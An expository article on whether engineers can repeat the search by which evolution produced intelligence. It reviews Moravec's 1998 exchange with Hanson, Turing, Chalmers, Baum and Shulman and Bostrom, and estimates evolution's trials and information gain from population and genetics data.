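# Evolutionary recapitulation as a route to artificial intelligence: how much search evolution did, and whether engineers can repeat it

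## The argument that engineers can repeat what evolution did

The evolutionary argument for artificial intelligence holds that because natural selection produced human beings without foresight, engineers, who have foresight, can produce machines of comparable intelligence. Computer scientists and philosophers have used versions of it since the middle of the twentieth century to argue that such machines are feasible, and sometimes to estimate how much work they would take. One version bases the estimate on the number of attempts evolution made. If evolution reached intelligence after a finite number of attempts, that number seems to limit how hard the problem can be, and the question is whether engineers could make as many attempts, or fewer and better ones. The roboticist Hans Moravec, of Carnegie Mellon University, put the argument in this form in March 1998, in an exchange with the economist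 Robin Hanson.

### The exchange of March 1998

Moravec (1998) argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, an article in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, that AI programs improve at the rate that researchers get faster computers. He estimated that matching the human brain would take 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second) and predicted that cheap machines would have that power in the 2020s.

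In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) asked whose computer determines the pace of AI progress. If it is the typical researcher's, a funder could speed up the field by dismissing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest, and Hanson asked whether Moravec would endorse that. He also questioned Moravec's choice of examples, which were chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Many AI researchers had avoided these problems because they thought computing power was the obstacle, and had worked instead on problems where the obstacle was how much a program knew. Hanson asked why faster hardware should bring progress on the problems limited by knowledge.

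Moravec replied the same day, saying that most human intuition is unconscious and needs both enormous computing power and "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". He proposed building that foundation in stages, through a series of robots that would parallel the evolution of the human brain. On 23 March, Hanson asked whether the link between hardware and progress also held for acquiring all that knowledge.

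In his reply of 24 March, Moravec granted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers received huge computers overnight, but he held that computing power set the pace for the time being. He assumed that AI could come from "a feasible (but non-zero!) amount of engineering trial and error", because evolution had produced natural intelligence in a limited number of "survival experiments". He put that number at no more than about 10^18, including all the failures. He added that engineering had already repeated a lot of evolution's work.

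Four days later he returned to the question of firing researchers. He now argued that ten people with supercomputers could not do enough trial and error. Information technology as a whole, he said, had been repeating the evolution of nervous systems at about ten million times the original speed, because hundreds of thousands of workers made frequent small contributions and occasional large ones. Many of these contributions depended on luck, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". In the last reply of the exchange, Hanson said this was only the start of a model, since it left out how many trials the job needs, what each one costs, and how the rate of success depends on researchers and machines.

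Moravec gave no derivation for either number at the time. Two years later, in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000), he explained the factor of ten million by comparing the growth of the largest nervous systems with the growth of computer memory, but he left the 10^18 unexplained.

### Natural selection as a search

The phrase "survival experiments" describes natural selection as a search through possible designs. Organisms in a population vary because mutation alters their genes and sexual reproduction shuffles them. Some of these differences affect how many offspring an organism leaves, which biologists call selection. Offspring inherit their parents' genes, so useful variants become more common, and new variation builds on them. Nobody has to understand why a variant works. But because the process has no foresight, selection does not favor a change that would help only in combination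 with ten later changes.

A trial here is one variant tried and judged, either an organism that lives and does or does not reproduce, or a design that someone builds or runs and then assesses. Search effort is the total work a process does to find a design. People measure it in trials, generations, bits of information gained or computation. Converting between these units requires further assumptions, because a single trial can be a bacterium that divides within the hour or a whale that breeds for decades.

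An evolutionary algorithm is a computer program that improves candidate solutions by repeated variation and selection. Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, describe an example with two-wheeled robots in a looping maze. Each robot had eight distance sensors connected to a simple neural network that drove the wheels. Its "genome" was a string of bits that set the strengths of the network's connections. A population of 80 started with random genomes, and each robot received a score for how well it moved through the maze. To make the next generation, the experimenters paired and recombined the highest-scoring genomes and added random mutations. Within 100 generations, or at most 8,000 trials per population, most robots drove around without hitting anything.

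A fitness function is the rule or test that decides which variants to keep. In this experiment, it was the rule that scored each robot's drive. A fitness function can have consequences that its author did not plan. The best of these robots settled at about half their top speed, because their sensors refreshed only every 300 milliseconds and faster robots ran into walls.

Recapitulation means repeating the stages, or the search, by which evolution produced intelligence, whether engineers do so with evolutionary algorithms or ordinary design work. Natural selection does not reward intelligence directly. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), a philosophical study of arguments like Moravec's, Shulman and Bostrom point out that greater intelligence often requires more energy and delays an animal's maturity, so selection may not favour it even where it is useful. An engineer running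 an evolutionary algorithm can choose a fitness function that rewards intelligence directly.

The computation needed to run trials on a computer can be measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one arithmetic operation. A computer's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it performs per second. Japan's K computer, the fastest in the world when Shulman and Bostrom wrote, ran at about 10^16 FLOP/s. A year has roughly 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the machine could perform about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. The number of trials this allows depends on how much computation the fitness function needs to assess one design. A year's computation is enough for 300 billion trials if each assessment takes 10^12 FLOP, but only 3,000 if each takes 10^20.

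### Five premises

Moravec's claim of 24 March fits into one sentence, but its conclusion, that engineers can reach AI by a feasible amount of trial and error, rests on more than the sentence contains. Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. Evolution found intelligence in a limited number of trials.
2. That number sufficed without extraordinary luck.
3. An engineering trial achieves at least as much as an evolutionary one.
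4. People can afford the trials needed.
5. Engineering has already covered much of the ground.

Moravec stated premises 1 and 5 outright, and premise 2 is implicit in his word "because". If evolution on Earth produced intelligence by a fluke, the number of trials it took would reveal very little about how many the problem normally takes, and engineers could not expect the fluke to happen again. People cannot tell from their own history whether it was a fluke, since a planet where the search failed has nobody on it to ask the question. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers see only the places where observers appeared. In their extreme case, only one planet with life in every 10^1000 produces human-level intelligence, but the inhabitants of that planet would still see that evolution had succeeded there.

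Premise 3 sets how many organisms count as equivalent to one prototype, and premise 4 depends heavily on that number. A million engineers who each tested a thousand designs a year would run a billion trials a year, and would need a billion years to reach 10^18. If one prototype is equivalent to only one organism, human labour is nowhere near enough. Someone who accepts the argument has to hold that one engineering trial achieves as much as very many evolutionary ones, that computers will run most of the trials, or that engineers have already made most of the progress needed.

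Moravec drew on all of these. In April 1998 he told another commentator, the Polish computer scientist Włodzisław Duch, that if Darwinian trial and error had made the small steps towards intelligence, human technological search could make them too, "especially since we can cheat by occasionally peeking at the biological answers". That supports a favourable exchange rate. Moravec later added that increasingly powerful machines would take over a growing share of the design search. The factor of ten million describes how much progress was made.

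If premises 1 to 4 hold, AI is feasible whether or not anyone has started building it. Premise 5 concerns how much work remains, and therefore when that work might be finished. The premise can also support premise 3, because engineers who repeated in decades what took evolution hundreds of millions of years must be getting more from their trials or running them much faster. But that support depends on machines having repeated what evolution did, and a similarity between two growth curves is weaker evidence of this than Moravec's wording suggests.

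### From Turing to Chalmers

The computer pioneer Alan Turing (1950) arrived at the comparison with evolution after estimating the labour needed to program a machine that could pass for a human in written conversation. He thought the machine would need no more than about 10^9 binary digits of storage. At his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, some sixty people might finish the job in fifty years, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket", and he wanted a faster method.

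Turing proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. Nobody would get such a "child machine" right at the first attempt, so the experimenter would have to teach one, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared the structure of the machine to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He hoped that this process would be faster than evolution. "The survival of the fittest is a slow method for measuring advantages", he wrote, whereas an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of the kind of mutation that will cure it. This is premise 3, though Turing offered it only as a hope and did not estimate how much faster the process would be. Floreano and Keller credit him with the first proposal that Darwinian selection could generate efficient control systems. But in Turing's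 process a person does the selecting and makes deliberate changes, so it is closer to Moravec's engineering trial and error than to an evolutionary algorithm that runs by itself.

Moravec (1976) argued in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* that computers were about a million times too slow to match the nervous systems researchers were trying to imitate, and that this lack of power explained AI's disappointing progress more than any deep difficulty in the problem did. He noted that intelligence had evolved independently in vertebrates and in cephalopods (octopuses, squid and their relatives), and took this as a sign that it might be easier to build than people assumed. He concluded that the examples in nature should give us confidence that we can do the same "in short order", much as birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible before anyone built an aeroplane.

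In the same essay, Moravec offers an explanation of how a search with limited resources can get so far. The number of possibilities that must be examined to find the best assembly of parts usually grows exponentially with the number of parts. A design with 30 parts and ten options for each has 10^30 combinations. But a designer, or evolution, can work in stages, first settling small subassemblies and then combining them. Ten subassemblies of three parts each require examining only 10 × 10^3, or 10,000, possibilities, plus an allowance for overall planning. In general, Moravec says, effort then rises exponentially with the size of each stage but only linearly with the number of stages, apart from a small planning term that is exponential in the number of stages. The result will probably be bulkier and less efficient than the best possible design. On his account, evolution worked this way through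 atoms, amino acids, proteins, cells, organs and animals. Working in stages saves effort wherever the value of each subassembly can be evaluated separately, but the essay gives no reason to think that intelligence can be divided up this way other than the fact that it evolved.

*Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, a 1978 revision of Moravec (1976), states the underlying principle that if a device is too difficult for our technology to design, we should not expect to find it in the biological world. "Conversely", it continues, when we do find something that evolved, designing an equally good one is "not an impossibly difficult task". The second statement restates the first as its contrapositive, so it adds no support. Both amount to the claim that human technology searches at least as well as evolution does. The revision also replaced "in short order" with a more cautious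 phrase about the time that other technological accomplishments had taken.

Objections had arrived within weeks of the first version. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, a computer file from May 1976, was presumably written by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, since it sits in a directory that bears his initials. The writer shared Moravec's general optimism but doubted that the AI ideas of the day would yield human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power, and thought that existing computers might reach it if programmed well enough. The writer also observed that most of the two billion years of evolution apparently went into the lower levels of life, perhaps even into single cells before sex evolved. This helps Moravec's case, because an engineer who has electricity and metal does not need to repeat that part.

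Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, built on the same consideration in 2008. As Shulman and Bostrom report, he argued that people could repeat evolution's progress in much less time and with much less computation, because the insights that matter for AI lie in the structure of nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old. He accepted that matching evolution's full resources, without such reductions, was far out of reach. He also saw promise in replacing nature's fitness function with a smooth series of pure intelligence tests.

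The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) reduced the argument to two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and "if evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI (before long)", by which he meant within centuries. He supported the second premise with essentially Turing's reasoning, that evolution worked without any forethought, so people, who have some, should manage much faster. Chalmers listed possible objections, including that evolution may have needed an enormously complex history that nobody could duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. He then amended the first premise to say that evolution did its work "mechanically and nonmiraculously", so that anyone who thinks it needed extraordinary luck must reject that premise. The amendment makes the reasoning tidier but doesn't settle whether evolution needed such luck. Chalmers thought the argument made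 a prima facie case, but he disagreed with Moravec about the obstacle. Chalmers took it to be software, because the right algorithms had still to be found.

### Arguing from difficulty and arguing from evolutionary algorithms

Chalmers's second premise leaves open how people would produce AI, given that evolution produced intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom distinguished two answers that earlier writers had treated as one.

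The argument from problem difficulty uses evolution as evidence of how hard it is to create intelligence. Evolution produced human intelligence, so producing it must be "non-hard" for evolutionary processes. If it is non-hard for them, it is not extremely difficult for engineers, by whatever method, and what is not extremely difficult will probably get done before too long. Shulman and Bostrom accept that evolution did produce intelligence and are willing to grant the last step. They worry that the step from evolution to engineers requires optimism about human problem-solving, which has to be supported by evidence from somewhere other than evolution. Too much optimism would also make the argument pointless, because anyone confident that engineers can solve even problems that blind selection can't solve has no need to show that selection solved this one.

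The argument from evolutionary algorithms shares the premise that intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce. It adds that computers will before long be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, as much search as natural selection carried out in our ancestry. Running evolutionary algorithms on those computers should then produce comparable results, including human-level intelligence, and engineers would not strictly need any ingenuity of their own. But Shulman and Bostrom judged that a straightforward simulation would still require too much computation after another century of hardware growth at the historical rate, unless cleverer search greatly reduced the amount needed.

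The two arguments lean on different premises of the five:

| Premise | From problem difficulty | From evolutionary algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited number of trials | No figure needed | Needed as a figure, converted into computation |
| 2. No extraordinary luck | Needed | Needed |
| 3. Engineering trials at least as good | Needed, and carries most of the weight | Close to automatic if the software copies natural selection faithfully; a substantive claim once it takes shortcuts |
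| 4. Affordable trials | Needed in a loose sense | Needed in a strict sense, as computing power |
| 5. Much ground already covered | Helpful | Not needed |

Moravec's 1998 version falls between the two. He counted evolution's trials as if he meant to rerun them on a computer, but he expected engineers to do most of the searching by ordinary design, with biology as a guide. He therefore needs a figure for premise 1 and, for premise 3, the assumption that a little design work can replace many trials. An error in either would change the estimate of how much work is left.

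## How many trials evolution made

Life on Earth has a finite history, so the number of trials behind human intelligence must have some limit, as premise 1 requires. Its size depends on which lives count as trials. The smallest count is the number of generations in our line of descent. A larger one includes every individual in our ancestors' populations, even those that left no offspring. A third covers all animals with nervous systems, and the largest covers every organism that has ever lived. The largest count is about 10^30 times the smallest. Moravec gave Hanson the figure of 10^18 without saying which count he meant.

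### A reconstruction of Moravec's figure

The biologist Richard Dawkins says our ancestor 185 million generations ago was a fish, according to Open Culture's *Richard Dawkins Explains Why There Was Never a First Human Being* (2012). NRICH, a mathematics education project, shows how to check this figure by dividing the duration of each stage of our ancestry by the typical generation time at that stage. For 60 million years of mammals, this gives 30 million generations if they bred on reaching maturity at two, but only 2.4 million if they bred at the end of a 25-year life. The total across all stages is between 20 and 155 million, or about 34 million if parents bred midway between maturity and death.

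These numbers are at least nine orders of magnitude below 10^18, so Moravec must have been counting individuals. One set of round numbers comes close to his figure. Suppose that our ancestors had nervous systems for 500 million years, bred once a year, and lived in populations of a billion. Then the number of trials is

5 × 10^8 generations × 10^9 animals = 5 × 10^17,

which fits "no more than about 10^18". This is a reconstruction, and Moravec may have reasoned differently.

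The population of a billion is the weakest of these assumptions. Shulman and Bostrom put the human population before agriculture at under 10 million. *Quantifying the relationship between genetic diversity and population size* (Buffalo, 2021) estimated the populations of 172 animal species from their body sizes and geographic ranges, and found that chordates, the group that includes the vertebrates, tend to have smaller populations than other animals. But Reducing Suffering's *How many wild animals are there*, a compilation of population estimates, cites a claim that bristlemouths, small deep-sea fish, number between 10^14 and 10^15. Nobody knows how abundant our fish ancestors were, but if they were as abundant as bristlemouths for 100 million years and bred once a year, they alone account for at least 10^22 trials.

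Moravec also meant his figure to include "all the failures", and a census of living animals misses most of those. A female dust mite lays 60 to 100 eggs, and in a stable population all but two of the offspring, on average, die before reproducing. Buffalo notes that in many marine animals, females produce very large numbers of young and hardly any larvae survive. If half of the billion animals in the reconstruction were females and each laid 10,000 eggs, each generation would contain 5 × 10^12 trials, and the whole history 2.5 × 10^21. Someone could reasonably leave most of these out, because the death of a larva that happens to drift into a predator's mouth is weak evidence about its genes, but the count would then exclude failures that Moravec meant to include.

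### All animals with nervous systems

Moravec's figure of 10^18 is far too low if trials in other lineages count too. Shulman and Bostrom cite a 1952 estimate that 10^19 insects are alive at any time. At three generations a year for 400 million years, that makes about 10^28 insects, ten billion times Moravec's figure.

In newer censuses, mites and springtails far outnumber insects. In *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023) combined measurements from about 500 sites and estimated, to within a factor of two, that there are 10^19 soil arthropods, the group that includes insects, spiders and mites. More than 95% of them are mites and springtails, which zoologists do not class as insects, so the soil holds at most about 5 × 10^17 insects, of which 5 × 10^16 are ants. Arthropods that live above ground add little to the total, so on these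 figures there are probably fewer than 10^18 insects alive today. This lowers the estimate of insects that have ever lived to about 10^27, but mites and springtails also have nervous systems, and including them keeps the total for land arthropods at about 10^28.

Nematodes, or roundworms, are more numerous still. In *Soil nematode abundance and functional group composition at a global scale* (2019), van den Hoogen, Geisen and colleagues counted the worms in 6,759 soil samples and used maps of climate, soil and vegetation to estimate that the top 15 centimetres of the world's soil hold 4.4 × 10^20 nematodes. That is more than four hundred times Moravec's figure, and it includes only worms alive now. Nematodes have existed for between 500 million and a billion years, according to *The Use of Plant Growth-Promoting Bacteria to Prevent Nematode Damage to Plants*, an agricultural review. At that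 population, one generation a year over the shorter period gives 2 × 10^29 worms, and ten a year gives 2 × 10^30.

The figure is still too low if the count includes only vertebrates and leaves out animals such as nematodes, which have only a few hundred neurons and arguably were never serious candidates for intelligence. Reducing Suffering puts the world's fish at between 10^13 and 10^15, in a table that its author calls amateur estimates. At one generation a year for 500 million years, that makes between 5 × 10^21 and 5 × 10^23 fish. Even mammals, at 10^11 to 10^12 alive at a time, would reach 10^18 individuals within ten million years.

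All these estimates assume that past populations resembled today's, which may be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. Even an error that large would not bring the count for all animals near 10^18. Moravec's figure therefore makes sense only as a count of the populations in our own line, and even then it leaves out most of the young that died.

### Baum's count of all creatures

Eric Baum, a physicist turned AI researcher, gave a much larger number in his 2004 book *What Is Thought?*. According to Shulman and Bostrom, he very roughly estimated that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have existed on Earth. Palermo (2020), in *Book Review*, quotes Baum as putting the number of creatures in the search that led to humans at 10^35, the logarithmic midpoint of that range.

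Baum used the number to show that evolution cannot have worked by brute force. He treated a genome as a program and considered a search that tries every possible program in order of length. There are 2^n programs of n bits, so each additional bit doubles the work. 10^35 trials are enough to test every program of up to about 116 bits. Moravec's 10^18 trials would cover about 60 bits, and 10^40 would cover about 133. Baum estimated that the program in human DNA is 80 million bits long. Both Moravec's and Baum's numbers are far too small for blind enumeration to find a program of that length, so their disagreement hardly matters for this argument.

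Baum then considered a better algorithm, one that finds the best n-bit program after n^4 trials. For 80 million bits it would need about 4 × 10^31 trials, and evolution may have made that many. The size of the count matters here, since 10^18 trials would fall short by more than thirteen orders of magnitude. But the fourth power is only an illustration. If the work grew with the square of the length, 6 × 10^15 trials would be enough, and Moravec's figure would be ample. Judging how hard a problem is from the number of trials therefore requires knowing how efficiently the search used them.

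Baum attributes evolution's efficiency to hill climbing, which keeps a good design and makes small changes to it. Each change is tested in a body where everything else already works, so a gain or loss in fitness can be credited to that change. A random search over whole genomes would give no such information about the parts.

### Checking the count against living and past cells

Nearly all organisms are single cells, so a count of cells is a fair test of Baum's range. Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate of 4 to 6 × 10^30 living prokaryotes, the bacteria and other microbes whose cells have no nucleus. If that estimate is right, the bottom of Baum's range is too low to include every organism that ever lived, because more than that number are alive today.

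Later work has somewhat lowered the estimated number of living cells. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) reports that samples from more locations reduced estimates of the microbial mass beneath the seafloor by a factor of about 100. It also reports that about 90% of the world's bacteria, by mass, live deep underground, where populations take from several months to thousands of years to replace themselves. An estimate that assumes all bacteria divide as fast as those in a laboratory culture would therefore greatly exaggerate how many have lived.

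In *How much life has ever existed on Earth?*, the earth scientist Peter Crockford and his colleagues avoided this problem by starting from carbon. Oxygen isotopes in ancient salt deposits carry traces of how much carbon living things were taking up when the salt formed. The team used such evidence to estimate that organisms have taken up 10^20 tons of carbon since life began. They then used the present ratio of carbon uptake to cells to estimate that this carbon had supported between 10^39 and 10^40 cells, compared with about 10^30 alive now.

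Organisms today take up about 200 billion tons of carbon a year. At that rate, the historical total would take only 500 million years to reach, although life is at least 3.8 billion years old. The early biosphere was much less productive. *Productivity of the biosphere before it was powered by the sun*, an entry in the BioNumbers database of biological measurements, gives its output before photosynthesis as a thousand to a million times lower than today's. Multiplying a modern census by the whole age of life would therefore overcount the organisms that have lived.

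An estimate based on microbial mats gives totals of a similar size. *Mesophilic microorganisms build terrestrial mats analogous to Precambrian microbial jungles* describes living mats that resemble those on the early continents. Its measurements of photosynthesis imply that each cell divides about five times a day, and that mats covering all the land would produce between 7 × 10^25 and 10^28 divisions daily, or between 2 × 10^37 and 4 × 10^39 over a billion years. Complete coverage is an extreme assumption, but the result shows that Crockford's total is not absurdly high. The best current estimate for all organisms thus lies at the top of Baum's range, at least ten thousand times his middle figure.

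### Which organisms belong in the count

Counting only animals instead of all cells reduces the number of trials by about ten orders of magnitude. If Legg is right that the search relevant to AI began with nervous systems, most of that reduction applies to the search engineers would have to repeat. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that molecular evolution, which engineers can skip, may have accounted for a large part of all selection. Much of the rest came from contests, such as the one between immune systems and parasites, that have little to do with intelligence.

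Baum thought some of the relevant progress came earlier, because evolution had also been improving its own search. Sex, for example, lets a population gather useful variants faster and survive a higher rate of mutation. Introns, stretches of DNA that interrupt genes, may let recombination swap whole building blocks instead of cutting them at random, though Baum acknowledged that this idea was controversial. Hox genes and other genes that control development act as switches for entire structures, so a single mutation can alter where a limb grows or how large a brain becomes. These switches let evolution try out combinations of parts that already worked. Baum expected selection to favour such mechanisms, because the lineages that survived repeated upheavals were those able to find new solutions quickly.

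On this view, part of the method that produced brains had itself evolved in the billions of years before animals, so leaving out those years makes the problem look easier than it was. Drawing on Baum's work, the physicist Stephen Hsu observed in *Eric Baum* (2009) that most forecasts ask how much computing power it takes to simulate a brain and ignore how much it took to evolve one. Based on a crude estimate of the computing power evolution took, he thought the outlook for AI was poor even if computers kept improving for a long time. He thought the best hope was to "cheat" by using what nature had already found, particularly by imitating the human brain.

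Baum's examples do not all support counting every microbe. Hox genes belong to animals, so the period Legg would count already includes much of their evolution. Sex is older, but an engineer can copy it in a few lines of code. Floreano and Keller's robots exchanged parts of their genomes from the first generation, without any earlier search to discover recombination. Engineers with computers seem equally able to do without the genetic code and the chemistry of the cell. They cannot so easily copy an encoding in which small random changes often produce a sensible new design. A plain string of bits that sets connection strengths lacks that property unless somebody builds it in. Legg's count is right if people can write a good encoding themselves. If they would have to evolve it, some of the earlier trials belong in the total, though nobody has worked out how many.

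Moravec's figure, at the lower end of the scale, is disputed in a similar way. Counting only our own ancestors and other members of their species relies on hindsight. Five hundred million years ago, nothing marked out one small swimming animal as the ancestor of a species that would build computers. Someone repeating the search without knowing the answer would have to run the other lineages too, and those would count as failed trials. Other species also shaped our ancestors as predators, prey and competitors. An engineer, however, knows that nervous systems like ours work and can concentrate on them. The narrow count may therefore be a fair measure of the search that remains for engineers, but it greatly understates the search evolution did.

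### Trials in parallel and trials in sequence

All of these totals are a population multiplied by a number of generations, so a billion animals living for one generation count the same as a single line of descent lasting a billion generations. But the billion animals all start from the same parents' genomes, and none can build on what another has achieved. In the long line, each generation starts from designs that have survived so far.

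Buffalo gives animal mutation rates of between 10^-8 and 10^-9 per letter of DNA per generation. At the higher rate, in a population of a billion animals with two copies of the genome each, every possible single-letter change appears about seven times in each generation. A population a thousand times larger would produce the same changes about seven thousand times each. It would also find more combinations, but a population would need about 5 × 10^16 animals for two particular changes to turn up together in one new genome copy, and every further change multiplies that number by 300 million. If each change helps on its own, the original population can collect them one after another over many generations.

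A useful mutation can take a long time to spread, and most of the population cannot build on it until it has. By a standard approximation in population genetics, a mutation that raises the number of surviving offspring by 1% takes about 4,000 generations to spread through a billion animals, and twice as long in a population of 10^18. Sexual reproduction lets improvements accumulate faster, because those that arise in different animals can combine in their descendants and spread at the same time. But each improvement must still arise first, and sexual reproduction cannot transfer improvements from insects to vertebrates.

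Large populations also contain less variety than their size suggests. In the simplest theory, genetic diversity rises in proportion to the number of individuals. Population sizes in Buffalo's sample span twelve orders of magnitude, but diversity spans only three, a mismatch known as Lewontin's paradox. Selection can reduce diversity by removing variation at neighbouring sites in the genome, but Buffalo found this effect too weak to explain the paradox. Buffalo measured diversity mostly in DNA that has little effect on the animal, so the results do not count useful mutations directly. They are still a reason to doubt that a trillion times as many animals explore anything like a trillion times as many designs.

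The histories of different animals look much more alike when measured in generations. Insects that breed three times a year have had about 10^9 generations in 400 million years, only five to sixty times as many as separate us from our fish ancestors. Most of the gap between 10^18 and 10^28 comes from trials made in parallel. Engineers need not match the number of insects, but they cannot make up for missing generations simply by buying more machines. Someone who tested 10^18 designs at once would have the best of the first generation, but would still have to run the later generations one after another.

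Counting generations also strengthens Baum's case for including early life, because by far the most generations in our ancestry came before there were any brains. Crockford's totals imply that cells have been replaced, on average, between two and twenty times a year. If that rate held for our ancestors during their three billion years as single cells, they went through roughly 10^10 generations or more before the first animal. At the rate of five divisions a day in the microbial mats, the number would be about 5 × 10^12.

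The table lists the counts from the shortest line of descent to all life. Counts marked as reconstructions are the named source's figures multiplied by the assumptions given.

| Count | What it includes | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^7 to 2 × 10^8 | Generations from early fish to humans | NRICH; Dawkins, as reported by Open Culture |
| About 10^10 to 5 × 10^12 | Generations of our single-celled ancestors over three billion years | Reconstruction from Crockford and the mat study |
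| 5 × 10^17 | A billion animals in our own line, for 5 × 10^8 one-year generations | Reconstruction of Moravec's figure |
| At most about 10^18 | "Survival experiments", with failures; lineages not specified | Moravec, in reply to Hanson |
| 2.5 × 10^21 | The same billion animals, with 10,000 eggs per female | Reconstruction |
| 5 × 10^21 to 5 × 10^23 | All fish, at one generation a year for 500 million years | Reconstruction from Reducing Suffering |
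| About 10^28 | All land arthropods, at three generations a year for 400 million years | Reconstruction from Rosenberg and colleagues |
| 2 × 10^29 to 2 × 10^30 | All soil nematodes, at one to ten generations a year for 500 million years | Reconstruction from van den Hoogen and colleagues |
| 10^30 to 10^40 | All creatures that have existed on Earth | Baum, as reported by Shulman and Bostrom |
| 10^35 | Creatures in the search that led to humans | Baum, as quoted by Palermo |
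| 10^39 to 10^40 | All cells that have ever lived | Crockford |

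## How much natural selection learns from its trials

The number of organisms that lived and died shows how many trials evolution involved, but not how much information selection gained from them, because an animal killed by a falling rock counts as much as one killed by a faulty gene. Population geneticists measure this gain in bits, where one bit is the information needed to decide between two equally likely alternatives. Their estimates of how much selection can gain range from a fraction of a bit per generation to thousands of bits. Premise 3 depends partly on this figure, because the less information each organism yields, the easier it is for one engineering trial to match many evolutionary ones.

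### Keeping partial successes

As Baum argued, evolution cannot have tried every possible genome. The human genome is about 3 × 10^9 letters long, and each letter can be one of four. Even a stretch of 100 letters has 1.6 × 10^60 possible versions, far more than the number of cells that have ever lived.

Guessing a ten-letter word shows how a search can succeed without trying every possibility. There are 26^10, or about 1.4 × 10^14, possible strings. A guesser who learns only whether the whole string is right needs about 7 × 10^13 guesses on average. A guesser who learns which letters are right can keep them and work out one position at a time, which takes at most 26 guesses per position, or 260 in total. Each additional letter multiplies the first search by 26 but adds at most 26 guesses to the second, so the first grows exponentially with word length and the second linearly.

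Wilf and Ewens (2010), in *There's plenty of time for evolution*, apply the same idea to 20,000 genes and let the guesser work on all of them at once. They suppose each gene has a one-in-40 chance of a favourable mutation in any round. A blind search would face 40^20,000, or about 10^32,000, combinations. If favourable mutations are kept once they appear, the full set is complete after about 400 rounds, so the number of combinations is not an obstacle. The calculation leaves out the time each mutation needs to spread through the population, which can be thousands of generations, so evolution would take much longer than the 400 rounds suggest.

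Natural selection acts on whole organisms rather than evaluating each gene separately, and it can keep a partial success only if that success already helps the organism. Biologists picture this as a fitness landscape, where each genome is a location and its fitness is the height there. Wilke (2014), in *A critique of Chatterjee et al. The time scale of evolutionary innovation*, notes that adaptation reaches the top in logarithmic time if the landscape is perfectly smooth and has a single peak. If partial successes gave no advantage, selection would do no better than blind guessing.

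### The cost of replacing a gene

In 1957 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated how many deaths it takes for selection to replace one version of a gene with a better one. Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel (2023) retrace his argument in *Substitution load revisited*. The argument assumes a population of constant size N in which each organism has one copy of the gene. A fraction p of the organisms carry the better version, and the others have an extra risk of death s, called the selection coefficient.

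1. In each generation (1 − p)N organisms lack the better version, and s(1 − p)N of them die who would have lived with it. Haldane called these selective deaths.
2. If s is small, the better version's share of the population grows by about sp(1 − p) per generation.
3. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the number of selective deaths per unit of increase in p, which is N/p. The selection coefficient cancels out.
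4. Adding these deaths up from the starting share p₀ to a share of 1 gives a total of N × ln(1/p₀).

Stronger selection therefore replaces the worse version of a gene sooner but requires the same number of deaths. If the better version starts in one organism in 10,000, the replacement takes 9.2N deaths, where N is the number of organisms that die each generation. This doubles to 18.4N in organisms with two copies of each gene, if one copy of the better version gives half the benefit of two. Haldane took 30N as a typical figure. He also assumed that at most 10% of deaths are selective, which allows 0.1N selective deaths per generation, so each replacement needs 300 generations. At one generation a year, 500 million years would allow about 1.7 million replacements.

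Haldane's 10% was a guess. Matheson and colleagues found that later authors had all repeated it without evidence. They were the first to test it, using survival records for 517 genotypes of thale cress, a small weed, in eight growing conditions. A much higher proportion of deaths contributed to adaptation than Haldane had assumed, and the resulting limits on the speed of adaptation were very permissive. The plants grew in pots, so the exact proportion may differ in wild populations. On Haldane's arithmetic, a share of 50% would shorten the wait from 300 generations to 60.

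Joseph Felsenstein, another population geneticist, reinterpreted the cost as one that a population bears when its environment deteriorates and its old genes no longer suffice. A population that cannot bear the cost dies out rather than replacing its genes more slowly. Favourable mutations that spread in a stable environment impose no cost. On this view, Haldane's figure limits how fast a species can keep up with a worsening environment, which is different from how fast selection can improve a brain.

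### From deaths to bits

Converting replacements into information requires separating the effects of selection from those of chance. Watkins illustrates the difference with a thought experiment in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel* (2008). A prisoner can send messages only by breeding fruit flies. She chooses which flies reproduce and releases the last generation, and a friend outside catches one fly and reads its genome. The information that selection put into the genome is whatever the friend can work out from it about her choices, so DNA changes due to chance add none.

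The geneticist Motoo Kimura used a related definition, based on how improbable a result would be without selection. If chance alone decides, a gene version with a share p₀ of the population has a probability p₀ of eventually taking over. Selection that makes the takeover nearly certain therefore adds log₂(1/p₀) bits, or 13 bits for a version that starts at one in 10,000. This equals Haldane's cost per organism, ln(1/p₀), divided by ln 2. Kimura's *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution* (1960) put the cost at 0.199 per generation, or 0.29 bits, which gives a total of the order of 10^8 bits since the start of the Cambrian period, 500 million years ago. His *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961) interpreted this total as the improvement in organisation of higher animals over their Cambrian ancestors.

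Kimura's total is probably too high on his own assumptions. He used Haldane's rate of one gene replacement per 300 generations. At that rate, 0.29 bits per generation amounts to 86 bits per replacement, far more than 13. Having two copies of each gene increases the number of deaths needed for a replacement without adding proportionately more information. At 13 bits per replacement, the total since the Cambrian falls to about 2 × 10^7 bits.

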